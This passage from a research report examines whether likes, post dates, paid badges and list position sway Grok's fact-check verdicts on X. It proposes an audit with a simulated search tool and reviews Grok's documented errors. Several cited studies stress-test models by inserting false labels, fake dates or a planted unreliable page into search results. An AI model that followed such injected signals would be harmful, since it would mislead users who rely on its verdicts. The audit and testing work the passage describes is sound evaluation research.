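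Neither study tested Grok, and both used follower counts instead of likes or blue checks. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) includes an example with a label more like a badge. DeepSeek-R1 correctly picked the best of several products, but was misled when the researchers added a false "Amazon's Choice" label to a worse one. They chose that case as an illustration, so it shows only that such a label can mislead a model.

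People may react less to engagement counts than models do, so a model trained on human writing won't necessarily treat likes as people do. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), the number of likes, shares and comments shown with a headline had no significant effect on how accurate people thought it was, across about 21,000 ratings.

### Newer dates on the same passages

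Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked seven GPT, Llama and Qwen models to rank 100 passages by relevance to a query. They then added false publication dates and asked again. They dated the first-ranked passage 1926, the second 1927, and so on, up to 2025 for the last. The average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and query set. The furthest any passage moved was 95 places.

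Because the dates rise by one year per place, a shift of 4.8 years means that the passages in the new top ten originally ranked about five places lower on average. Some of that shift could be noise, because the original top ten had the ten oldest dates and any reshuffling that brought in other passages would make it newer. Places 11 to 20 also became newer in most cases, which is better evidence of a real preference because random changes there could have made them either older or newer.

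In a second test, on four of the models, Fang and colleagues took pairs of equally relevant passages and dated the one the model had preferred to 1980 and the other to 2025. The preference reversed in up to 25% of pairs on average. Some of these reversals may be noise, since almost any edit can flip a near-tie.

Grok wasn't among the seven models. The dates in these tests were also decades apart, while posts about a closed airport might be minutes apart. A model that favours a passage from 2025 over one from 1980 may treat posts from 9:05 and 9:40 alike.

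### Where a post stands in the list

Position can matter a lot when a model has little else to distinguish its sources. Schuster and colleagues found that many of their models strongly favored either the first or the second table when neither had a named source. For longer lists, *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) found that accuracy on questions about text and images generally fell when the key document was in the middle. For images, accuracy was 11% higher with the document at the end. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), this dip is most prominent in shorter inputs, and ten posts would be a short input.

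These differences shrink with real search results. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found that good search systems put misleading passages near the top along with useful ones. A poor position then weakens the effect of both, so position makes little difference overall. Arranging the passages to suit the model's preferred positions worked no better than shuffling them.

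*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that search repeatedly and write up their conclusions. These systems adopted a false conclusion in 66.2% of cases when the misleading results were at the front of the list, 65.5% when they were spread through it, and 64.5% when they were at the back. If Grok behaves similarly, whether a false post is among the ten results matters much more than its position among them.

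### Two studies to copy from

An audit of Grok can borrow much of its design from two studies, though neither included Grok. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six GPT and Claude models questions about the US midterm elections and a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. He varied only a short note about the user. A note that the user liked a certain publisher made the model 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to cite that publisher among its first three sources. A note that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect. So one sentence about the user can change how a model uses the same search results, although Hagar measured citations, not verdicts.

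The other study, *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026), is closer to fact-checking. AlDahoul and Zaki asked models whether real political claims were true and attached an invented profile of each claim's poster. In one model, OLMo-2 32B, about 2% of verdicts differed when only the poster's job changed, for example from accountant to line cook. None of the seven commercial models they tested was more doubtful of posters with lower-status jobs. A signal such as a badge might have a similarly small effect, so an audit needs enough claims to detect an effect that small.

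### Choosing claims that someone has since settled

The auditor needs claims with a known answer to score a changed verdict as better or worse. Published fact-checks are a convenient source. *VeriTaS* (2026), a set of test claims for automated fact-checking, draws on Google's database of fact-checks and accepts only publishers that belong to one of two professional networks. Fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods, so a model that always answered "false" would score well on their claims alone. To prevent this, the auditor would have to add true claims from the same events.

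Grok's training data may already contain the answer to an old claim. If Grok learned in training that an airport stayed open, a badge on a post saying it closed won't change the verdict. The audit will then find no effect, but that result won't apply to today's news, which is too recent to be in the training data. Invented claims avoid this problem, but they lack the detail of real posts.

A better approach is to collect posts while a story is breaking. The auditor saves the Top and Latest results every hour, along with a wider pool of matching posts, and waits for the facts to come out. If the audit uses a model that xAI trained before the story broke, the claims will be newer than its training data. The saved posts will also have the like counts they had at the time, whereas a search a year later would return posts with a year's worth of extra likes and miss any that had been deleted.

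### Giving the model a simulated search tool

The auditor then connects the model to a search tool that returns the saved posts instead of searching X. The tool should offer the same functions as xAI's own, including fetching threads, and return posts in the same format. Live search has to be off, or the model could look up what was later learned about the rumour. The auditor should also tell the model that the current date is the date of the rumour.

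Grok writes its own queries, which may differ between runs. To control for this, Hagar returned the same ten results whatever the model typed. This gives a clean comparison, but it removes the choice between Top and Latest, which may matter a great deal. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) uses a looser method. It ran real searches, had another model rewrite the results to support a wrong answer, and stored each edited version so that repeating a query returned the same text. An auditor could use Hagar's method to test badges and like counts, and the looser method to test the whole search.

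The edits also have to be consistent. If a post has 40,000 likes in the search results and 40 when the model fetches its thread, the model may react to the contradiction.

### Changing one thing at a time

The auditor can now run each claim several times, with one difference between the runs:

| What changes | What stays the same | Effect measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An affirming post has 40 likes or 40,000 | All text, posts, positions, dates and badges | Cue |
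| The post is five minutes or three hours old | Everything else | Cue |
| The author has a badge or doesn't | Everything else | Cue |
| The list is in ranked or shuffled order | The posts, with their signals hidden | Order |
| The posts are the top ten or a random ten from the pool | The number of posts, with their order shuffled and signals hidden | Selection |

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) uses the same design as the first three rows. It keeps the content of academic papers fixed and varies only signals of authority.

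Recency is the hardest of these signals to test fairly, because newer posts deserve more weight when the facts change. To test it, the auditor should choose claims whose truth didn't change during the period, such as whether a video shows a particular city.

The test also needs two controls. The first is an edit that shouldn't affect the verdict, like Hagar's houseplant. For posts, this could be a different random ID number. The second is an edit that should affect it, as when AlDahoul and Zaki told their models that a poster had two earlier posts rated false, and checked that the models became more doubtful. If a similar edit didn't change Grok's verdicts, finding that badges didn't change them would mean little, because the test might not be sensitive enough to detect any effect.

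In their tests, six of the seven commercial models rated how likely a claim was to be false from 0 to 100, and the poster's record raised those ratings by 1.3 to 7.0 points. But the one-word verdicts of three models barely changed. An auditor should therefore collect both verdicts and ratings, in separate runs. Readers of X see the verdict, but a rating can reveal an influence that is too weak to change most verdicts and might change a close one.

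In other runs, the badge should go on a post that denies the claim. If verdicts shift toward the badged post's position in both cases, the model is treating the badge as a sign of reliability. If they shift toward "true" whichever post has the badge, the shift has another cause.

Asking Grok whether badges influence it is not a useful test. Wan and colleagues found little relation between how convincing a model rated a passage and how often the model sided with it. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the answer significantly contradicted the models' behaviour.

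### Measuring random variation

Language models can give different answers to the same question. AlDahoul and Zaki happened to send their verdict questions to the Claude models twice, and 96 to 97% of the verdicts matched. At that rate, 12 to 16 verdicts in 400 would change without any edit. Grok might vary more, because a slightly different search query can return different posts.

The auditor can measure how much verdicts vary without any edit by running the unedited version of each claim at least twice. Hagar ran every combination of model, question and note ten times. He also kept the articles in the same order with and without a note, so that their order couldn't affect the comparison. Mixing edited and unedited runs in random order also helps. If all the unedited runs took place on Monday and all the badge runs on Tuesday, a model update by xAI in between could look like an effect of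 the badge.

Running each claim more times doesn't make up for testing too few claims. Ten runs on each of 40 claims give 400 verdicts, but if three of those claims are very sensitive to badges, they will dominate the result. The auditor should average the runs for each claim first and then compare claims.

### A worked example with 400 claims

Suppose the auditor runs 400 claims once with a badge on an affirming post and once without it:

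| | "True" with the badge | Another verdict with the badge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **"True" without the badge** | 160 | 20 |
| **Another verdict without the badge** | 40 | 180 |

The badge moves 40 verdicts toward "true" and 20 away from it. This raises the share of "true" verdicts from 45% (180) to 50% (200), so the badge has an implicit credibility weight of five percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether this could easily be chance. It uses only the 60 claims whose verdict changed, and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each change were equally likely to go either way:

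(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 = 6.67

A statistic of 6.67 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, which means that if the badge had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur in about 1 in 100 audits. The 340 claims whose verdict stayed the same don't enter the statistic, but they do affect the size of the shift. If the same 60 changes occurred among 4,000 claims, the p-value would be the same, but the shift would be only half a percentage point.

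The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 points, so the true effect could be trivial or fairly serious. The evidence is also weaker if the auditor tested five signals and the badge gave the strongest result. Multiplying the p-value by five, a standard correction for the most extreme of five tests, gives about 0.05. That would justify a second audit on new claims before anyone concluded that Grok gives paid accounts more weight.

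Detecting small effects takes far more data. If 15% of verdicts changed, as here, but the net shift was one percentage point, the auditor would need about 12,000 claims for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 400 claims, a non-significant result would not rule out an effect of several points.

Whether the shift made Grok worse depends on which claims were true. Suppose half of the 40 verdicts that moved toward "true" were on true claims, and so were half of the 20 that moved away. Grok would gain a net ten correct "true" verdicts and ten incorrect ones. If a badge deserved some weight, it should have produced a larger net shift toward "true" on the true claims than on the false ones. In the earlier example, a badge had a likelihood ratio of 1.07, which would justify raising a 45% probability to about 47%. If the share of "true" verdicts is a fair measure of the model's confidence, a rise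 from 45% to 50% is about three times as large as the badge justifies.

### Separating selection, order and cue

The five-point shift in this example is a cue effect, because both runs had the same posts in the same positions. But it could understate the influence of a paid badge on X, because changing the badge in a fixed list doesn't measure any priority that subscribers get in search.

The four runs described earlier, from a random shuffled list with hidden signals (A) to the full ranked list with visible signals (D), cover all three routes. If Grok answered "true" to 40% of claims in run A, 48% in B, 49% in C and 52% in D, selection would account for 8 points, order for 1 and visible cues for 3. Hiding the like counts, dates and badges would remove a quarter of the 12-point difference. The runs with a single edited signal would show which signal contributed most to those 3 points.

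Selection is the hardest part to measure because it requires a good sample of the posts that the ranking left out. An auditor can't get one from Top alone. It would help to save every post that a broad query returns in Latest order, but X might still omit some, and a random sample from an incomplete pool would give a misleading baseline.

Researchers have measured how the selection of material affects answers in systems where they control the search. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compares four versions of a search model while keeping the answering model, its instructions and the ordering of passages fixed. The versions favoured different parts of a document, and answers were more accurate when the relevant information was in the favoured part. Replacing the most skewed version with a balanced one reduced this unevenness by 77 to 84%. An auditor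 with access to both Top and Latest results could run a similar test on Grok by swapping one set for the other.

A smaller test can show how much one post affects the verdict. *SafeSearch* (2025) adds a single unreliable web page to otherwise genuine search results and checks whether the answer changes. It adds the page only to the first search, so the system has a chance to find better evidence later. For Grok, the extra post could be the viral rumour that the airport has closed. If the verdict rarely changes when that post appears, its high position in Top does little harm. The test should also keep the number of near-identical posts constant, because the models that Schuster and colleagues tested were very sensitive to repetition.

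In some runs, Grok will not search X. If it answered 100 of the 400 claims without searching, the badge could have affected only the other 300, and the net change of 20 verdicts would be 6.7 points among those. The five-point figure is the average effect users would experience, while the 6.7-point figure is the effect when a badge appears in what Grok retrieves.

### What such an audit can't show

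The model that xAI sells to developers may have different instructions and a different search tool from the one behind @grok, and copying xAI's published prompts may not remove these differences. The simulated tool might also show the model a badge that the real tool leaves out, in which case the audit would measure a weakness that never affects anyone on X.

Test results from settled claims may also not apply to breaking news, where likes and badges could affect the verdict more because there is little web coverage to check posts against. Saving posts as events happen reduces this problem, but stored results still can't change as the model works. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) lists missing live changes in ranking and missing signals of freshness as limitations of its stand-in for web search.

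The result also applies to only one version of Grok. AlDahoul and Zaki compared two models that different developers had trained from the same base model, and only one became more doubtful of posters with lower-status jobs. An update to Grok could likewise change whether badges affect its verdicts, so the audit would need repeating after each major release.

### Checking the live bot

An auditor can also collect @grok's public verdicts and compare each with the X search results at the time. This tests the live system, with its actual instructions and whatever search tool it uses. If verdicts followed the majority of the top ten posts even when that majority was wrong, the laboratory result would be much more convincing.

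But such a match could arise without any influence from the ranking. Suppose Grok relies only on news reports, answering "true" to 80% of the claims that the press has confirmed and 20% of the rest. Suppose also that popular posts tend to agree with the press, so the press has confirmed 75% of the claims that the posts in Top support and 25% of those they don't. Grok would then answer "true" to 65% of the claims those posts support and 35% of the others. The 30-point gap would look like strong evidence that Grok follows popular posts, even though it hadn't read any.

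Bobek and colleagues found that users call on Grok a median of 5.18 hours after a thread begins. By then a rumour may have gained likes, news reports and a Community Note, which makes it even harder for an auditor to tell which of them affected the verdict. Comparing verdicts on the same claim an hour apart removes differences between claims, but the news may have changed during that hour.

Missing data can also distort the comparison. Wack and Warren recovered Grok's replies to 36,053 requests, 75.3% of those in their sample. If the missing replies were more often wrong, or more often about posts that were later deleted, the recovered replies would make Grok look more accurate than it was.

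Buying likes for a live post to see whether the verdict changes would break X's rules and, if it worked, spread the rumour to real people. It is safer to have several accounts ask @grok about the same post within a minute or so. The news and the ranking will have had little time to change, so most differences between the verdicts must come from random variation or from results being personalised to each account. Having each account repeat the question would help to tell these apart.

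The auditor could test the same claims on the developer version at the same time. If the two versions' verdicts matched about as often as each version's own verdicts did when the test was repeated, the laboratory results would be more likely to apply to the public bot. The two versions could still reach the same verdicts from different evidence, so the comparison should include some claims on which the popular posts are wrong.

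## What Grok's public verdicts show

Most public studies of Grok's fact-checks examine whether the verdicts are right or how people use them. They seldom record which X posts Grok retrieved, so they give only indirect evidence of the effect of likes, dates or badges. The most direct evidence comes from a small test in early 2025, in which a journalist looked at the posts Grok cited.

### The posts Grok cited before the German election

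Marina Adami questioned Grok-2 shortly before Germany's federal election of 23 February 2025, and described the results in the Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate*. She asked in English and German about voting rules, party policies and Elon Musk's interventions in the campaign. The overwhelming majority of the sources Grok cited were official websites or news organisations, such as Reuters, Tagesschau and the BBC. It also cited X posts, and Adami couldn't tell how it chose them. Some were very popular while others had very little engagement, and only some came from accounts with blue checks.

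This is decent evidence against a crude rule, such as citing only the most-liked posts. It can't rule out a preference for popular posts, because Adami gave no counts and had no sample of the posts that Grok could have cited but didn't. For example, her description would fit well if half of the cited posts had more than 1,000 likes. If only 2% of all matching posts had that many, those posts would be 25 times as common among Grok's citations as among the matches.

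Two details suggest that the topic of a post mattered more than its likes. For an English question about immigration policy, four of the six X posts Grok listed were from InfoMigrants, a news service for migrants. For a question in German, some of the posts were in Spanish. A German keyword search would be unlikely to return those unless they matched on a name such as "AfD", so Grok may have used semantic search, which might ignore likes.

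Grok's clearest mistakes don't seem to involve X posts. Answering in English, it said that people whom a court had declared legally incapacitated couldn't vote in Germany, a restriction that ended in 2019. It also described an exception to the 5% threshold for entering parliament as if it applied only to the former East German states. Grok listed no sources for either answer, so it may have relied on its training without searching.

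Adami stressed that her test was not academic research. She tested the chatbot a few weeks before @grok began replying in public threads. The test covered an election with plenty of official information and press coverage, so her result is most relevant to well-documented claims, where X's ranking was unlikely to matter much.

Grok's choice of sources can also differ a lot from one task to another. Fratzscher (2026), in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, compared how five chatbots rated possible future governments in Germany and the state of Saxony-Anhalt. SuperGrok, the paid version of Grok, rated the AfD as the most effective on almost half of the economic and social indicators, and relied mostly on the party's own sources. This is a serious bias in sourcing, but relying on one party's material differs from relying on popular posts, and rating a hypothetical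 government is a very different task from checking a post.

Even a list of citations may be a poor guide to what Grok read. In February 2025 the journalism magazine CJR gave Grok-2 and Grok-3 quotes from 200 news articles and asked for the publisher, date and web address of each. Grok-3 identified the right article only 21% of the time, and 102 of the 200 citations led to an error page. The source lists that Adami examined were probably more reliable, because the interface displayed them separately from the answer. But they show only what Grok found, and a listed post may not have affected the answer.

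### What agreement with fact-checkers can and can't reveal

Renault and his co-authors have revised *@Grok Is This True?*, their study of fact-checking requests, several times. In the September 2026 version, as summarised by Wack and Warren, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In the February 2026 version, which used 100 posts, these rates were much further apart, at 54.5% and 64.0%.

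A gap of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance in a sample of 188 posts. If the estimate is roughly right, X's ranking can't be making Grok's verdicts much worse overall, unless Grok would otherwise agree with professionals more than they agree with each other. But an average can hide serious errors on a few kinds of claim. For example, if breaking news made up 5% of the sample and poor search results cut Grok's agreement on it from 59% to 31%, overall agreement would fall by only 1.4 points.

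The low agreement among the fact-checkers suggests that many of the posts people ask about have no obvious answer. A like count or a verification badge could most easily change Grok's verdict on these posts. They are also the hardest to use in an audit, because there is no agreed answer to compare the verdict with.

Comparing Grok with its rival Perplexity doesn't isolate the influence of X posts, because the bots also use different models, instructions and web searches. In the February version of *@Grok Is This True?*, the two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. The remaining 33.8% were milder disagreements. Popular X posts might have caused some of the direct contradictions. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether the most-liked X posts at the time supported Grok's side of those contradictions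 more often than Perplexity's.

Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of raters had done in earlier work. This is weak evidence against the idea that Grok repeats whatever is popular on X. Adami describes a Musk-led trend toward right-wing content on X, and a bot that followed the most popular posts there would probably have rated Republican-leaning accounts more favorably. Popularity could still have had a smaller effect that narrowed the gap between the two groups.

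### Likes on the questioned post

Wack and Warren had a much larger sample of verdicts, from January and February 2026. From 47,899 requests to Grok, they identified 19,042 questioned posts that had received a verdict of true or false. Grok judged 51.4% of them true. When the researchers weighted each post in proportion to its likes, the share was 50.7%.

They also sorted all the questioned posts in their sample into fifths by number of likes:

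| Fifth of questioned posts | Median likes | Share judged true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest likes | 161 | 54.9% |
| Second | 1,400 | 53.0% |
| Third | 4,394 | 50.6% |
| Fourth | 11,151 | 49.8% |
| Most likes | 36,039 | 49.1% |

The share of questioned posts that Grok judged true falls by 5.8 percentage points from the least-liked fifth to the most-liked fifth. Each fifth has almost 4,000 verdicts on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a drop of that size. If Grok treated likes on the questioned post as a strong sign of truth, the share should rise with the number of likes.

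But the drop doesn't prove that Grok ignores these likes, because popular posts may be less accurate. If 58% of the least-liked posts and only 45% of the most-liked ones were true, the table would look the same, but Grok's verdicts would be about three points too harsh on unpopular posts and about four points too generous to popular ones. The like counts also date from August 2026, months after most of the verdicts, so a post in the top fifth may have had few likes when someone asked about it.

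Wack and Warren had Perplexity check 600 of the records, 200 for each of Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts. Among those it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of the false ones. Sorting the disagreements by likes could show whether Grok was too generous to popular posts more often than to obscure ones. The result would be very rough, because each fifth of the posts, ranked by likes, would have only about 40 true verdicts. Both models may also make the same mistakes. A larger check would take little extra work, though, because the researchers have released their coded data.

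### Why the likes on retrieved posts are missing

A larger problem is that these figures cover only the posts that users asked Grok about. X's search ranking affects which other posts Grok retrieves as evidence, and the data don't include likes on those posts.

For instance, a small account might repeat the rumour that Northport airport has closed, in a post with 12 likes. A user asks Grok about it, and Grok searches in Top order, finds a post with 40,000 likes making the same claim, and answers "true". The verdict came from the popular post, but the table would record it as a true verdict on an unpopular one. Enough cases like this could even help to produce the slightly higher share of true verdicts in the lowest fifth. The result is therefore evidence on whether a questioned post's own popularity makes Grok more likely to call it true, but hardly any evidence on the selection effect.

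Grok's replies could fill this gap if they named the posts behind them, but most don't name or link any source. In Wack and Warren's sample of roughly 30,000 replies, only 30.4%, about 9,200, did so, and outsiders can't trace the rest. Even the sourced replies may not identify every X post Grok used, because the researchers counted any named outlet, document or institution as a source. A reply that cites Reuters may also draw on X posts it doesn't mention.

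Answers that name their sources are probably not typical. Grok may be more likely to name a source when it has used a news report than when it has combined posts by strangers. "Reports confirm the airport is closed" could refer to two newspapers or to three accounts repeating each other. An auditor who looked only at answers with named sources might conclude that Grok relies on the press, simply because that sample would leave out most answers that rely on X posts.

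Grok's public replies don't include the list of searches and retrieved posts that comes with its responses to developers. An auditor can run a similar search but can't know whether Grok received the same results. The list would let the auditor check whether Grok had selected Top, how many likes each post had, and which side the posts supported.

Repeated requests about the same post give some indication of how consistent Grok's verdicts are. Wack and Warren's figures imply that 233 posts received both a "true" and a "false" answer. At most 4,530 posts received more than one such answer, so Grok contradicted itself on at least 5% of them. New evidence, random variation or personalised search results might each explain some of the contradictions. Sorting them by the time between the two answers would help separate new evidence from the other causes, because little new evidence is likely to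 emerge within a minute.

### Most users ask Grok before a correction appears

The age of the evidence matters most when a false post starts to spread and corrections have only begun to appear. Two studies show how often people turn to Grok at that stage. Bobek and colleagues analysed 169,137 exchanges from 7 March to 28 May 2025, and Wack and Warren compared their 2026 sample with the full public record of Community Notes.

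| | Bobek and colleagues, 2025 | Wack and Warren, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts with a visible note where a user had asked Grok first | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Typical timing | Request to verify 6 hours after the post, visible note 21 hours after it | Visible note 7.3 hours after the first request |
| Median time Grok took to reply | 2.7 minutes | 59 seconds |

The six-hour and 21-hour medians aren't directly comparable because they come from different groups of posts, so the 15-hour difference between them doesn't measure how long people waited. Wack and Warren's 7.3 hours is the better estimate because they measured the delay for each post separately. In both studies, Grok usually answered the first request before X displayed a note.

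The choice between Top and Latest can also matter after six hours, because by then a viral rumour may have tens of thousands of likes and a new correction only a few dozen. Timing alone can't show which search Grok ran, so these studies show when recency could have changed a verdict, but not whether it did.

A correction often exists before readers can see it. Of the questioned posts that got a note, 45.5% already had one written before the first request to Grok. The median first note was written half an hour after the request. Most of the delay therefore came from rating the notes, and Grok could have had better evidence earlier if it had access to notes still under review. Some of those notes would have been wrong, which is why X has people rate them. Since 84.4% of the questioned posts never got a note, Grok has to find its evidence elsewhere for most claims.

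Grok may also be reducing the supply of Community Notes. Indicator reports that a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared participation in the program after Grok's launch with a projection based on the three months before it. The numbers of requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. If Grok caused the shortfall, it was discouraging people from writing notes, which are some of the evidence that helps it correct its own answers.

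### The fake airport video and other cases from June 2025

Individual errors can be more informative than averages because they sometimes show what misled the model. DFRLab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published from 12 to 15 June 2025, during the Israel-Iran war, and identified almost 130,000 about the conflict. Nearly half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

The AI-generated airport video described earlier had more than 6.8 million views. Its uploader insisted it was real and told people to ask Grok. Users tagged the bot 353 times and it replied 312 times, sometimes confirming the damage and denying it within the same minute. The post's popularity can't explain contradictory answers given seconds apart, because its view count barely changed in that time, but it could have made "true" more likely in all of Grok's answers.

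Poor image recognition explains more of the errors. The only text in the video was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic, but Grok gave it as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", and in some replies it placed the scene in those cities or in Tehran. An earlier, real missile attack on Tel Aviv's airport on 4 May also made the fake look plausible, and some answers linked the damage to it. DFRLab doesn't report Grok citing another X post that vouched for the video.

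The Community Note on that post is better evidence about recency. The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok then used the note 67 times to say the video was inauthentic. Grok can evidently use evidence that is a minute old. But a note is attached to the questioned post, so Grok may have received the two together, without searching. Its quick use of the note doesn't show that it would have found a reply or a new post just as fast, or given it as much weight.

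In another case, users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok said in several replies that the footage appeared to be real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were accurate accounts of real strikes, but Grok treated them as confirmation of the fake video. Changing how X posts are ranked would not have prevented this error, nor would a rule that the press is more reliable than X.

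DFRLab also reports the closest thing to a public test of whether the blue check affects Grok's answers. Users asked Grok whether two accounts, Daily Iran Military and another with an official-looking name, belonged to the Iranian state. Both had Premium subscriptions. Grok called Daily Iran Military "the official account of Iran's military" in one reply and said it was not official in another, and it was similarly inconsistent about the other account. Because the badge was the same each time, it could not have determined the answer by itself. It may still have made Grok more likely to call the accounts official, but testing that would take more than a handful of replies and a comparable unpaid account.

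A fourth case shows that Grok does not always accept the claims in popular posts. A post with more than four million views claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies, which consistently said that it could not verify the claim. The best evidence was an older post in which the same author had made the same claim as an April Fool's joke. A search that favoured new or popular posts could easily have missed it, and finding it would have let Grok give a firmer answer.

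### Footage from the 2026 war

In March 2026 WIRED reported similar problems in the new war with Iran. According to LLMBase's *Wired Report* (2026), the disinformation expert Tal Hagin asked Grok to verify a post about Iranian missiles supposedly hitting Tel Aviv. Iranian state media had shared the video. Grok repeatedly got the video's location and date wrong, then shared an AI-generated image to support its conclusion.

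When Grok repeatedly gets a video's place and date wrong, it may have failed to recognise the footage, or it may have relied on a misleading caption from a popular copy. Checking whether posts circulating at the time gave the same wrong location would help distinguish these causes. Grok might have copied the location if many people had already named it, but it must have guessed if nobody had.

After the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, misleading posts could have made Grok reject real footage. Several posts claimed that videos from the school showed earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). ASL19 runs Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service that traced key footage to the school. Other posts blamed a misfired Iranian missile, often using unrelated material as evidence.

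ASL19 studied Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh in the year to 27 August 2026. Grok posted three on the day before the war began, 147 on its first day and 214 on the second. By 8 April, it had mentioned the service 560 times in 17 languages, including repeatedly in answers about Minab. Almost two-thirds of those mentions came in the first two days of the war, when popular X posts were likely to have the most influence. Grok could evidently find a specialist source quickly, at least some of the time.

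The sample can't show how often it did so, because ASL19 collected only replies that named Factnameh. If Grok had told 50 people that the school footage came from Afghanistan because a popular post said so, without mentioning Factnameh, the sample would include none of those replies. The sample is also small for a bot that published 450,000 posts in four days of the previous year's war. To compare the influence of the fact-check with that of the misleading posts, researchers would need all of Grok's replies about the footage, separated into those posted before and after Factnameh published its findings.

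The study identifies one practical obstacle to better evidence, which is that some fact-checking organisations block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI systems. In a global survey it cites, 14.6% of these organisations blocked them and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. If Grok's web search can't access a fact-check, X posts will make up more of its evidence, even if X ranks them the same way as before.

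### Errors that other chatbots make too

A chatbot that doesn't rely on X can give the same disputed answer as Grok. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes a case in which users asked Grok to check photographs. In one reply Grok said a reverse image search couldn't find their exact source, and in another it said they dated from the US withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. ChatGPT also traced them to Afghanistan. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, disputed both chatbots' accounts.

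If Grok and ChatGPT make the same error, the cause is probably something other than Grok's access to X. Both models may have matched the image to similar, well-known pictures from 2021. The shared error isn't conclusive evidence, because both models may have picked up the false explanation from the web, or a user may have suggested it in the question.

In August 2026, Full Fact asked several chatbots about AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels. Some answers were still wrong after Full Fact had published its own articles on the claims, so missing evidence wasn't the only problem. Either the models didn't find the articles, or they found them and gave them too little weight. In Grok's case, a popular X post could have competed with the article, but other models also made errors after publication, so the influence of X posts isn't needed to explain such errors.

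Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its regular benchmark, points to a problem with outdated information. Researchers put the same 22 questions to five chatbots, including Grok, every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The answers were usually right, but some chatbots quoted an allowance for asylum seekers that was more than a year out of date, and on 15 September DeepSeek named as prime minister someone who had left office in July.

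The examples in TRT Haber's account that name a chatbot involve Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, so they reveal little about Grok. But they show that favouring recent sources can prevent errors. A system that ignored the age of its evidence to avoid fresh rumours might give more answers like DeepSeek's. In the benchmark, the same model could also be right one day and wrong the next on the same question, so one good answer after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked.

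### When popular posts were the raw material

The clearest public examples of popular posts leading Grok to make false statements come from a different feature, the summaries of trending topics that X's Explore page began to show in April 2024. Grok wrote these summaries from popular posts. CJR lists some of the false stories that resulted, including claims that Narendra Modi had been ejected from India's government, that Iran had hit Tel Aviv with heavy missiles, and that the basketball player Klay Thompson had been accused of vandalising houses with bricks. The Thompson story appeared to come from a joke, as a "brick" is basketball slang for a badly missed shot.

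X designed this feature to summarise popular posts, so popularity determined what Grok read. The selection effect behind the errors is therefore known from the design and doesn't have to be inferred from the verdicts. In the Thompson story, the people who liked the jokes presumably understood them and weren't confirming that a crime had happened, but Grok treated their likes as evidence that it had.

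@grok is probably less vulnerable than the summaries were. An early version of Grok wrote them, and they were meant to describe what people were discussing. A user who asks "is this true?" gives the model a reason to doubt the posts, and @grok can check them on the web. A search for Thompson's name would have found no police report. The risk is greatest for claims so new that a web search would find nothing even if they were true, because the lack of news reports is then no reason to doubt them.

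### When Grok's error comes first

Grok's verdicts can also lead to popular posts that later seem to mislead it. In October 2025, after the "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration, Grok gave incorrect answers, and US politicians based many prominent posts on them, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. The dispute was over aerial footage of the protests shown on MSNBC. CJR reported that a Community Note wrongly cast doubt on the footage, and that a screenshot of the note spread before raters had finished assessing it. NewsGuard and the BBC found that the video was from that month's protest.

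In such a case, an audit that compared Grok's answers with the most popular posts could easily lead to the wrong conclusion that popularity caused the error. If Grok gives a wrong verdict at 9 a.m., a senator repeats it at 10, and the senator's post has 50,000 likes by noon, Grok's answer and the top search results will agree even though the error came first. The post's popularity could still contribute to a later error if another user asks at noon and Grok retrieves the post as independent support for its earlier answer.

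Posts and replies have public timestamps, so an auditor can at least establish which came first. For the protest footage, the auditor would find Grok's earliest wrong reply and check whether any widely liked post had already made the same claim. If none had, the error needs another explanation, such as Grok misreading the video. A rise in the share of wrong answers after the politicians posted, while the other available evidence stayed the same, would be much better evidence that Grok was relying on popular posts.

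## How the posts could be weighted instead

Without likes, dates and badges as trust scores, Grok would still need a way to weight each retrieved post. Several methods have research behind them, although none of the studies in this section tested them on @grok.

### Counting one origin once

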